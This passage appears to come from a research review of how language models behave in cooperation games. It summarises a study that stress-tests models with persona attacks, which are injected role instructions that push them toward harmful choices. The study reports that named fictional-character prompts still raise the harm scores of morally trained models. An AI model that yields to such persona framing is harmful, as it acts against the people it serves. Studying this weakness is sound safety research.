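A disposition should also persist when the prompt pushes against it. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested this with persona attacks, which are added instructions to adopt a role or outlook that conflicts with ethical behaviour. The models had trained on an iterated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. The test used written scenarios with four actions to choose from, and each action had a harm score from 0 to 1.

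The largest experiment used Gemma-2-27B, 205 scenarios and five random seeds. Some copies were rewarded for their payoff plus a moral score. This score was based either on their actions, as in Tennant and colleagues' work, or on another model's rating of their moral reasoning. Control copies received random rewards. All but one of the trained versions saw personas in a quarter of their training games.

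| Training | Cooperation in training | Harm score without an attack | Average rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 95% | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward, no personas | 95.8% | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Random reward, with personas | 95.4% | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral score for actions | 97.6% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral score for reasoning | 98.3% | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Every version cooperated in at least 95% of rounds, but the attacks affected some versions about six times as much as others. This difference would have been almost impossible to predict from the cooperation rate in the training game.

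The training had limits. Instructions to play a named fictional character still raised the harm scores of the morally trained versions to between 0.15 and 0.20. These versions' accuracy on a separate set of moral questions also fell from 78% to about 67%.

Even without an attack, the two moral rewards lowered harm scores, one by about a quarter and the other by about a third. These reductions are similar in size to the best result in *Pedagogical Games*, and they came from a pairwise dilemma, which is evidence that pairwise training can reduce harm elsewhere. But in a smaller test with 30 scenarios, the morally trained versions of Gemma-2-9B had slightly higher harm scores than the untrained model.

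The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The untrained 27B model already cooperated so often that the moral score for actions was positive in only 10 of 3,040 training responses, which left the model little to learn from. Singh suggests that these rare rewards may still have helped. Alternatively, the model may have improved just from seeing personas while it trained on its own payoff. In an earlier experiment, training on the payoff alone gave almost no protection, but that training didn't include personas. Training a copy on the payoff alone, with personas, would test this.

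### Does play in games predict teamwork?

These tests matter most if behaviour in games helps predict behaviour in useful work. Kumar and colleagues compared how their 41 models played the six games with how well they worked in teams. In each project, four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report while sharing a budget. GPT-5.4-mini rated the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the researchers rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1.

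They then estimated how each game was related to the ratings, holding the other games, model size and several benchmark scores constant. Each figure is a regression coefficient, the difference in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation difference between models in that game.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving more to one's group in the public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
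| Taking more from the shared resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Taking more when players can punish it | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Withdrawing more in the team production game | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative profile predicts how well it works in a team, but that need not mean that cooperation helps. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete, though higher in quality. The regression coefficients for taking from a shared resource when players can punish it and when they can't are both large but have opposite signs. That can happen when two measurements are so similar that a regression can't separate their effects, and then neither coefficient means much by itself.

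Withdrawals in the team production game are the most consistent predictor, but they are hard to interpret because a high average isn't simply a sign of selfishness. Ten players in two teams withdraw up to 10 units each from a shared pool and use them to do good work, and everyone earns a reward only if both teams do well enough. If all players withdraw the same whole number of units, both teams succeed only if that number is at least 6, so withdrawing 9 each is wasteful but withdrawing 3 each makes both teams fail.

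The estimates are also probably less precise than they look. The study has 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, but each model has only one set of game results, so there are only 41 models to compare. The regression has no separate term for other differences that make one model's reports consistently better than another's. If such differences account for 20% of the remaining variation, then with about 85 combinations per model, the true margins of error would be roughly four times as wide. None of the three public goods results would then be statistically significant, but the withdrawal results for quality and completeness still would be.

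The study compares different models, so it can't show whether training that changes how a model plays also changes how it behaves as a teammate. To find out, researchers could train copies of a single model on different games, give each copy the team task, and check whether the copies whose play changed most also changed most as teammates.
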